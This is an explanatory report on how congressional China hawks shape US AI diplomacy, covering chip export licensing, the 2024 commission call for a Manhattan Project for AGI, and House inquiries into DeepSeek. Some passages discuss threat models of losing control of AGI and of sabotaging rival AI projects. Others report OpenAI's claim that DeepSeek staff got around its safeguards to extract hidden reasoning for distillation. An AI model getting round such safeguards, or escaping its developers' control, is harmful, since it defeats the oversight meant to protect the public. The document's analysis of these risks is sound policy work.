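# Congressional China hawks and their influence on US AI diplomacy

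## Who the China hawks in Congress are and what powers they have

"China hawk" is an informal label for an American lawmaker or official, of either party, who favors confronting and restricting China over accommodating it. In the 1990s, a loose group of mostly conservative politicians and journalists who saw China as a serious security threat were nicknamed the Blue Team, after the color of the American side in war games. The hawks of the 2020s are a broader group, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of their main subjects. They want to limit China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and many of them distrust the deals a president might make with Beijing over AI.

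The president conducts diplomacy, but China hawks in Congress can influence it because the Constitution lets Congress regulate foreign commerce and decide how the government spends its money. A US negotiator can therefore offer China only what existing law lets the executive branch give, and has to consider what Congress might take back.

### Hawks of several kinds

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, is a security hawk. He wants to keep China from gaining a military or economic advantage over the United States, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who makes similar arguments, chairs the House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee), which the House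 created in January 2023. The Star's *Trump's China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* reports that before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Moolenaar advised him not to sell China the best American technology because the Chinese military could use it against American troops.

Other members' concerns about China come from trade. Charles Schumer of New York, who leads the Senate Democrats, proposed a 27.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods in 2005, long before AI chips were an issue, because he thought China was holding down the value of its currency at the expense of American manufacturers. Chinese cars now raise the same concern. Days before the May 2026 visit, a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill that would effectively ban electric vehicles running on Chinese software or hardware. The bill is titled as a security measure, but it would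 also shield American carmakers from cheaper competitors.

A smaller group is concerned mainly with human rights. Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, and Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, were among the main backers of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, which bars goods from China's Xinjiang region unless the importer proves they were not made with forced labor. Members like these care as much about how the Chinese police use a technology as about how the army uses it, so they can object to sales that a test based only on military use would allow.

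Since 2025 Democrats have also attacked Trump as too soft on China. On September 23, 2026, while the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit, Schumer held a news conference with Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls," according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by legislation and to keep Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, out of the negotiations. The White House responded that the same Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas.

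The Democrats' criticism is only partly partisan. An opposition party has obvious reasons to call a president weak, and some of the criticism would probably fade under a Democratic president. But Schumer and Kim had also joined two Republicans, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho, in sponsoring a bill on chipmaking equipment, and such a bill would constrain a Democratic president too.

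Not everyone in Congress is a China hawk. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said after returning from China in September 2025 that the two countries had to work out how to coexist. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the South China Morning Post that the supposed consensus on China had broken down. In the same article, David Meale, a former deputy chief of the US embassy in Beijing, described a "deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk." Congress's record on chips supports Meale's view. After Trump allowed sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China in January 2026, members of both parties introduced more than 20 bills to block Chinese access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and in March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to 0. Weiss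 may still be right about relations with China more generally, since a member can vote to restrict chips and still favor more contact on other issues.

### Export licenses and the chip scale

An export license is permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled product to a given buyer or country. Commerce publishes technical thresholds, and a chip that exceeds them needs a license before it can go to China. The seller applies, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review the application, and Commerce then approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. Commerce can also change the thresholds, or announce that it will consider a class of applications it used to refuse. Congress delegated these powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and none of these steps needs its vote, so a president can negotiate over chip exports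 at a summit.

Three levels of Nvidia chip matter to what China may buy: the H20, the H200 and the Blackwell generation. Nvidia cut down the H20 to fit under earlier US limits. The H200 is from the same generation but without the cuts, and does six to seven times as many calculations per second at the same precision. Blackwell is the next generation, and one of its chips, the B200, does more than twice as many as the H200. Calculation speed matters most for training a model. Memory speed also matters a lot for running a finished model, and the H20 is much less limited in that respect, so the gap between the chips depends partly on what the buyer wants to do.

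By late 2026 the US had taken a middle position on chip exports to China. The administration lets Nvidia sell the H200 there on condition that the US government collects 25 percent of the proceeds, according to Legis1, a congressional news service, but it has tried to stop B200s from reaching China through third countries. Commerce granted H200 licenses in May 2026, but Roll Call reported that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licenses had drawn little interest. Allowing these sales may therefore be worth less to Beijing as a concession than it appears in Washington.

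Licensing also leaves a gap that hawks call remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power on US chips in data centers outside China. The rules mainly cover the movement of chips, so a Chinese company can train a model on rented machines in Malaysia without importing anything. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one such site from a New York Times investigation, a data center that the Singaporean firm Bitdeer is building in Malaysia's Johor state and that may serve the Chinese company Tencent. Cotton has complained of remote access and smuggling together, but stopping smuggling requires enforcing existing law, while much remote access is legal and would take a new rule or statute to stop.

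### What a negotiator could offer

In talks with Beijing on AI, US officials have four kinds of thing to offer.

1. **Chips and chipmaking equipment.** The executive branch can grant these by license or withhold them, within whatever limits Congress has written into law.
2. **Market access for Chinese models.** Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. Washington can tolerate their use in the United States or restrict it. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back low-cost American models as a counterweight, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* relates.
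3. **Exchange of testing methods and incident warnings.** Each government could tell the other how it checks models for dangerous abilities, and alert it when something goes badly wrong. If officials keep controlled technical data out of the exchange, they need no export license for it.
4. **Limits on America's own AI development or use.** A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would fall here, and so would a cap on the training of very powerful systems. A president can give orders to the armed forces, but has much less power to stop a private company without a new law.

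One proposed bargain, called "chips for safety," would have Washington ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

Congress has the most leverage over chip sales, because they depend on a legal permission that it can withdraw. It has less over limits on American AI. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents often avoid that vote by making a political commitment, which their successors can drop. Congress has the least leverage over the exchange of warnings, which requires little money and which officials can approve on their own.

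### How Congress can bind a negotiator, or burden one

Congress can pass a law to forbid a sale, set conditions on it or order officials to act. The Ricketts bill, for example, would direct the Commerce and State departments to work with allied governments on matching controls for chipmaking equipment. A bill needs a majority in each chamber and, in the Senate, usually 60 votes to end debate. The president can then block it with a veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance.

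Hawks prefer to attach their measures to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, usually the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Constitution does not let the president strike out single provisions, so he must accept or veto the whole bill. In 2026 the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, agreed to include Cotton's chip-tracking bill in a package of amendments to the defense bill. Congress can also override a veto, as it did after Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

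Congress can use riders on spending bills to try to restrict talks with China. Since 2011, a provision named for Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. The first version also covered the White House science office, but its staff still took part in talks with Chinese officials that May. The Justice Department defended them, arguing that Congress could not use its spending power to stop the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500. No court settled the dispute. Congress could try a similar rider to block an exchange of AI testing methods, but a president could cite the Justice Department's argument to justify ignoring it.

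Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed that Congress review licenses for AI chips much as it reviews large arms sales. The executive branch must notify Congress of such a sale and wait, usually 15 or 30 days, while members consider a resolution to block it. This power is limited because, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress cannot block an executive decision by its own vote alone. The resolution must go to the president, who can veto it. Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override him. Review still brings delay and publicity, which can matter to a negotiator who has promised a quick delivery.

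A subpoena binds the person who receives it but does not change policy. Subpoenas work better on companies than on officials, because a committee that holds a cabinet secretary in contempt must normally ask the president's own Justice Department to prosecute. Hearings can still put pressure on both. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair, said national security "was jeopardized." Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let it happen. Two days earlier, House committees had interviewed Huang behind closed doors, after which the Foreign Affairs chair spoke of "willful blindness," according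 to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). Neither session changed a license, but both made the next license harder for Commerce to defend.

Letters, public appeals and nonbinding resolutions have no legal force. In the week before Xi's September visit, Moolenaar publicly warned Trump against concessions and asked for tighter technology restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). The recommendations of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body whose members congressional leaders appoint, aren't binding either. A president can ignore all of these, but letters, appeals and resolutions put members of Congress on record in advance, so he knows roughly who will object and how strongly.

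### The Congress that takes office in January 2027

Republicans control both chambers until January 3, 2027, when Democrats take over both. By December 5, Democrats had won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, up from the count of at least 258 on November 22 reported in Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). In the Senate, they took nine seats from Republicans, the most in almost 70 years, according to Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Their Senate caucus will have 56 members, according to Altimari and Lesniewski's *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (2026).

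In the most immediate change, Warren is in line to chair Senate Banking, the committee responsible for export controls, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026). A committee's majority chooses which bills to take up and can issue subpoenas. An aide said AI exports are on Warren's agenda, according to EconoTimes' *Warren’s Proposed Banking Agenda Targets Costs and Tech Oversight* (2026).

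Passing laws over Trump's objection will still take Republican votes. If every Democrat supports a chip bill, it needs four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the existing rules needed enforcement and no new legislation was necessary. Talking Points Memo nonetheless described a veto-proof majority as possible. The Wall Street Journal reported on December 4 that members of both parties were preparing tighter controls, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Emboldening China Hawks* (2026). Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, acknowledged that Republican interest might fade if Trump pressured the party, but he expected Warren and several Republicans on the committee to keep pressing Nvidia.

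The new Democratic majority will have to decide whether to renew the Select Committee, because House select committees expire with the Congress that created them.

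## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission is a congressional body that is older than the Select Committee and does not expire with each Congress. In November 2024, it advised Congress to race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across cognitive tasks. It proposed an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation came six months after American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks.

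### The Commission and its advice

Congress set up the Commission in October 2000, while debating permanent normal trade relations with China. Lawmakers approved the trade terms but wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch, as commissioner Michael Kuiken recounts in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of its 12 members, for two-year terms. They pick former officials, former congressional staff and China specialists rather than sitting lawmakers.

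The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. For USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners heard 59 witnesses, received classified briefings and traveled to Taiwan and Japan. All 12 then voted for a report with 32 recommendations, ten of which they marked as the most important. They voted on the report as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many would have backed each recommendation on its own.

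The Commission's advice is not binding, so its influence depends on members of Congress and staff who take up its ideas. To make that easier, it writes many of them as drafting instructions that name the law to amend or the official to direct. A trade-law bulletin, *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, describes the Commission's stance on China as generally hardline.

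### What the first recommendation asked for

In the first of its ten key recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every kind of mental work, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task."

That definition sets two different standards. A system that only equals people in every field would meet the first but not the second, so the program's managers could not be sure when they had finished. The ambiguity would also be a problem for diplomats, because a limit on AGI needs a threshold that both governments can recognize.

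The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, and the funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build something expensive for a government customer. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases in one contract.

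The Commission also wanted the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can make companies fill certain orders ahead of others. Most defense orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of commercial orders. A DX rating puts an order ahead of DO-rated orders as well, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few programs such as nuclear missile submarines. The Commission did not specify the items. If the rating covered advanced chips, a supplier would have to serve the AGI program before any commercial buyer, including a Chinese one with a valid export license.

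The text specifies no lead agency, budget or deadline, and it does not address safety. Kuiken told Axios that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he describes a set of contracts with AI companies and points out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project also relied on contractors. But the Army controlled the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced. The Commission did not address who would own an AGI system or who could order its developers to stop.

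### Who promoted the idea

Jacob Helberg became the proposal's main public advocate. He was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI tools to the US military. He gave an opening statement at the February 2024 hearing recorded in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). When the annual report came out that November, he told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI."

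Critics often treat the recommendation as Helberg's project, and Palantir could have gained from more federal spending on AI. But Kuiken, who had been Schumer's national security adviser, told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table." The idea therefore had a sponsor from each party's camp.

Helberg later moved from advising Congress to conducting diplomacy. Trump chose him for a senior State Department post in December 2024, and he became under secretary of state for economic affairs after the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. In that role he launched Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that coordinate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Pax Silica serves the broader aim of keeping the United States and its partners ahead of China, though it is not a program to build AGI. A commissioner's views can thus reach foreign policy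 through an appointment, without any act of Congress.

### The evidence that China was racing

The 2024 report contains a good deal of evidence that China was investing heavily in AI, both for economic growth and for military uses such as autonomous vehicles, data processing and decision-making. But the commissioners judged its success to be mixed. The United States led in total computing power, cloud services and AI models, and together with like-minded countries it led in advanced chips. China and the United States each had some advantages in data. The commissioners worried that Chinese firms could get around the chip gap by using cloud computing outside China.

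None of those findings is about AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report on the day it appeared and found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all in passages recommending the race. He asked why the Commission had left out evidence that China was racing if Helberg had solid evidence of it. He also found basic mistakes, including references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of the company OpenAI as a model. He compared the proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, which turned out to be false.

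One reply to Lovely was that people can misname a product and still be right about the stakes. He answered that a body proposing an arms race should have had someone with technical knowledge read the draft. The errors suggest weak review, but they have little bearing on what Beijing intended. The missing evidence is a more serious problem. The Commission puts some of its findings in a classified annex, so its members may have seen more evidence than they published, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did.

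Kuiken's explanation did not depend on secret evidence. He said he had told the other commissioners to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This argument for acting under uncertainty has some historical support. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before US intelligence expected it. But the same argument would justify racing any capable rival, whatever that rival was doing, and it does not support Helberg's flat statement that China was already racing.

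The evidence on China's aims is mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and to the risks. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has openly named AGI as his goal. But Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and saw AI mainly as a tool. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

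Most likely, some Chinese companies want AGI while the state is mainly interested in putting AI to use. A hawk could fairly object that the Party could still take control of a company's breakthrough. That possibility is a better reason to watch Chinese companies closely than to believe that a state-run AGI program existed in 2024.

### The argument for a state-led race

The Commission never set out its full argument in one place. Its report and the public statements of Helberg and Kuiken rely on these claims:

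1. AGI is possible, and close enough for a government program to affect who gets it first.
2. The first country to get it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. China is trying to be first, or could get there without warning.
4. The world would be better off if the US government had AGI than if the Chinese government did.
5. Federal contracts and priority orders would help the United States more than they would help or provoke China.
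6. The United States could control the system it built.

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the USCC's report, argues that a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, especially where there are first-mover advantages. The history of the atomic bomb complicates this claim, because the American monopoly lasted only four years and Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped end it. Supporters of a race can answer that AGI differs from a bomb because it could speed up further AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow. Whether leads grow or shrink is probably the most important disagreement in this debate. If rivals can copy each advance within months, the winner will have spent heavily on a brief advantage.

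In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, giving both sides an example. Kuiken and his fellow commissioner Randall Schriver thought it confirmed that the United States had to hurry, and Schriver told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. But the release also suggests that a lead would be hard to keep, since a Chinese company had followed an American advance within months.

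In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more fundamental objection. They argue that the assumptions that make winning a race to superintelligence attractive also make racing very dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. China would then have every reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. Both countries would be tempted to skip safety work, raising the chance of losing control of the system. If the United States won, a few officials or executives would hold enough power to endanger American democracy.

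Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other is holding back too, and it races only because it lacks that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Verification can solve a trust dilemma, at least in principle, if each government has a way to check that the other is not training a forbidden system, for example by monitoring large data centers.

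There are two good replies to this. First, verification may fail if developers learn to build dangerous systems with much less computing power, because smaller projects are easier to hide. Second, someone who expects AGI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can favor a race without accepting that China would risk war to stop it. This more moderate view avoids the trap but weakens the case for a wartime program.

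Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They too oppose a Manhattan Project, although they want the United States to compete hard with China. They argue that a project of that size would be hard to conceal and that China would act before it succeeded. China could steal the work, disrupt training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and they expect it to discourage both countries from seeking dominance.

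Their alternative keeps much of what congressional hawks want, including more chip manufacturing in the United States and tighter control of advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Opposing the Manhattan Project proposal therefore does not imply opposing export controls.

Deterrence by sabotage has its own weaknesses. A government must notice that a rival is close to AGI, and know where the work is happening, in time to interfere. If it overestimates the danger, it might attack an ordinary data center and start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. The theory also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If Chan is right that AGI is not their goal, they may not consider an American project worth a strike, but the United States would also have less of a rival to race against.

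Axios asked whether the commissioners had considered the risk that humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "definitely risks along the way," but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He addressed who should own the system, but a system that its developers cannot control would be dangerous whichever government paid for it. The recommendation included no testing or safety standard that might reduce this danger.

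### Congress and the Genesis Mission

As of early December 2026, Congress had not created the AGI program. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and administration officials, while Congress was busy with a large budget bill. Congress enacted two much more limited measures later that year. The budget law passed in July included $150 million for the Energy Department to prepare scientific data for AI and begin work on models for science. The defense bill enacted in December required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

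Congress did adopt other recommendations from the same report. The Commission had asked it to end the duty-free treatment of packages worth less than $800, and the July 2025 law repealed that treatment, effective in 2027. The Commission had also asked for federal control of American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, and the December defense bill created such a system. Both ideas had powerful supporters before the Commission endorsed them, so it deserves only part of the credit. The AGI program had no comparable group of sponsors in Congress. American companies were also raising enormous sums for AI without it, which made the need for federal money less obvious.

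The closest thing to the proposal was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and to have AI agents test hypotheses, in some cases with robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

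The Genesis Mission resembles the Commission's proposal in several ways. The executive order that created it describes a race for technological dominance, relies on partnerships with leading AI companies and gives a central role to laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which date from the original Manhattan Project. But the mission's goal is to apply AI to problems in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology, not to build AGI. It also lacks the tools the Commission wanted. An executive order cannot appropriate money or create new multiyear contracting authority, and this one did not give AI equipment a DX rating.

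That difference matters for negotiations because China could see the Genesis Mission as a large science program with military uses, like those both countries already run. A law ordering the government to acquire AGI before China would have been much harder to explain as anything but a bid for dominance.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The Commission's later advice deals more with trade, data and supply chains. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new agency for economic statecraft that would combine the offices that handle export controls and sanctions, because China had persistently evaded both. The 2025 report still described a technological race, with quantum technology at the center. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the Commission wanted a broad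 initiative to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology and AI, and warned that the leader would control the encryption of the digital economy.

In March 2026 a Commission working group published *Two Loops* (USCC 2026), which fits poorly with the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins. The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument is about manufacturing. It argues that Chinese companies use open-weight models across the country's manufacturing base, producing industrial data that they can use to improve their AI. Since open models reduce the computing power needed to deploy AI, China can gain from this cycle even without the best chips. If the working group is right, the United States could reach AGI first and still trail in robotics or manufacturing.

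USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, devotes one chapter to data and another to what its title calls "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights." The Commission made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes several that concern AI:

- **Chinese open-weight models.** Anyone using them for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data would need an independent safety evaluation and an authorization that expires after a set time. Developers would have to disclose more about where a model came from.
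- **Chips.** Congress would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that a company selling advanced AI chips to China must certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity needed in the United States. The test would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging.
- **Data.** A national data initiative would coordinate how the federal government manages its data. Data brokers could not transfer sensitive personal information to people under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with the consent of the person concerned.

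The chip recommendation shares one aim with the 2024 proposal, which is to get American AI projects their supplies sooner. A DX rating would have given their orders priority, while the certification would hold back exports that lengthen the wait. The certification would also limit a negotiator more directly than the rating, because a president could not promise chips to Beijing unless the seller could meet the test.

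The 2026 report also found that China trails in computing power and that the gap is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips," as quoted in Stan (2026), *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*. The Commission found that the Chinese military was still trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese firms were relying on remote access, which the Commerce Department issued rules to stop that same week. For hawks, these findings mean that chips are too valuable to trade for promises on AI safety. Supporters of a bargain could draw the opposite conclusion, since the US has to offer something Beijing values to get anything in return.

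### What a declared race does to offers of restraint

A declared race would damage US offers to limit American AI development more than any other kind of offer. If Congress had passed the 2024 recommendation, a president could still have proposed that both countries cap the training of very powerful systems, but he would have been running a program with a legal mandate to build one. Chinese officials could reasonably have doubted that he would cancel the contracts, or that Congress would let him. Without a law, a president has no such mandate to undo, but Beijing can still cite the recommendation as evidence of what influential Americans want.

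Hawks can point to a case in which an arms buildup led to restraint. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe and offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons at the same time. The Soviets walked out when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated this class of missile on both sides. Unlike NATO's decision, which included an offer of talks from the start, the Commission's recommendation describes a race and gives no conditions under which the United States would stop.

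The 2024 report was also skeptical of talks in general. It said that China used the promise of dialogue on narrow common interests to derail American competition policy. It noted that the two countries had agreed in late 2023 to limited cooperation in several areas, including AI, and complained that China had not changed its behavior since. A member of Congress who accepted this account would see an AI safety dialogue as a possible trap, even if it involved no concession on chips.

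Chinese officials and media have responded to the Commission and to talk of an AI race, but their public statements do not show that the AGI recommendation changed Beijing's position. In January 2025, two months after the report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that disorderly competition between countries over AI could become a "gray rhino," an obvious danger that people ignore. He did not mention the Commission. China also had good reason to ask for less competition, because it is behind the United States in chips.

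The Commission's reputation has affected its contacts with China. In July 2026 Kuiken led its first delegation there in seven years, and he complained afterward that the Chinese side had not arranged many of the meetings he wanted. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha, calls the Commission hawkish and quotes Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology. Simon said that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator, and sees risk and little benefit in letting technology executives speak to it candidly. He was describing a response to years of reports on supply chains, science and AI, so the AGI proposal can have been only a small part of the cause. This response may still hurt American policy, because commissioners who cannot meet Chinese developers will find it harder to learn whether those developers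 are racing.

The Commission's November 2026 bulletin, listed in USCC's *All Announcements*, reported proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. The rules could be a sign that Beijing now sees its best models as strategic assets, or simply a response to years of American chip controls.

Race rhetoric has not prevented every form of cooperation. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Such warnings do not slow either country's AI development, so officials who believe they are in a race can still offer them. A cap on training would require those officials to give up a lead, or the chance of one.

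## The House Select Committee's inquiries into Chinese AI

Unlike the Commission, the Select Committee consists of sitting members of the House, who can issue subpoenas and introduce bills. The committee published its two main inquiries into AI on April 16, 2025 and April 16, 2026. In both, it argues that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American chips and models.

### Powers and leadership

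The House created the committee in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, with 146 Democrats in favor. Its job under the founding resolution is to investigate the economic, technological and security progress of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and recommend policy. It can hold hearings but has no jurisdiction over legislation, as the law firm Wiley noted in *House Select Committee on the CCP Issues Report and 150 Policy Recommendations*. It therefore cannot approve a bill or send one to the floor.

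The Select Committee has no legislative jurisdiction, so its members introduce bills in their own names, which then go to a committee that does. Its first chair, the Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, did this in March 2024 with Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the senior Democrat. Their bill required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or have it banned. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law in April.

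Under Gallagher, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) also published an economic strategy that accused Beijing of making America more dependent on China while reducing China's own dependence. Gallagher left Congress in April 2024 and later joined Palantir, the company Helberg had advised. Moolenaar succeeded him as chair. Since then, much of the committee's work has been writing letters to companies and officials. On June 30, 2026 alone, it posted letters to five drug companies about clinical trials in China (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Companies don't always cooperate, and in September 2026 TikTok withdrew from a public roundtable with the committee.

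In January 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, replaced Krishnamoorthi as ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He and Moolenaar have since introduced bills together on magnets and fentanyl, though Khanna puts more emphasis on American workers and on regulating AI at home.

If the new House renews the committee, it will most likely do so in the rules it adopts when it convenes, as the House did in January 2025. Democratic support for the original resolution and the joint bills with Khanna make renewal plausible. A Democratic majority would choose the chair, however, and could turn the inquiries toward Trump's chip sales. It could also let the committee lapse and leave the subject to standing committees such as Foreign Affairs, which, unlike the select committee, can approve bills.

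### The 2025 report on DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) three months after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. The report makes claims about data, censorship, copying and chips, some with much stronger evidence than others.

DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms part of the report's claim about data. It says that the company stores users' data in China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. The app collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns. The report also claims that the data passes through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. This claim relies on the security firm Feroot, which found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's login page. The report acknowledges that the extent of any transmission "remains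 unconfirmed." The Associated Press had reported in February 2025 that researchers saw no data going to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, though they could not rule it out for other users. People who download the open-weight model and run it on their own computers send DeepSeek no data.

The report says DeepSeek alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. The figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software. Promptfoo wrote 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre, and the model refused 1,156 of them. Because the prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, the figure does not show how often the model refuses in ordinary use. Still, this is the best-supported of the claims, since anyone can repeat the test and Chinese rules openly require AI services to reflect "core socialist values."

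The claim about copying concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the intermediate steps of reasoning are especially useful, which is why OpenAI hid most of those steps from its customers. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract the hidden steps, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. It also found phrasing in R1 that matched that of its own models. According to the report, DeepSeek staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels. The committee concluded that distillation was "highly likely."

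OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the committee did not publish the underlying records. Similar phrasing alone is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT-written text and any model trained on web pages will absorb some of it. DeepSeek's researchers gave this explanation in a *Nature* paper in September 2025 and denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. The account records would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI released them.

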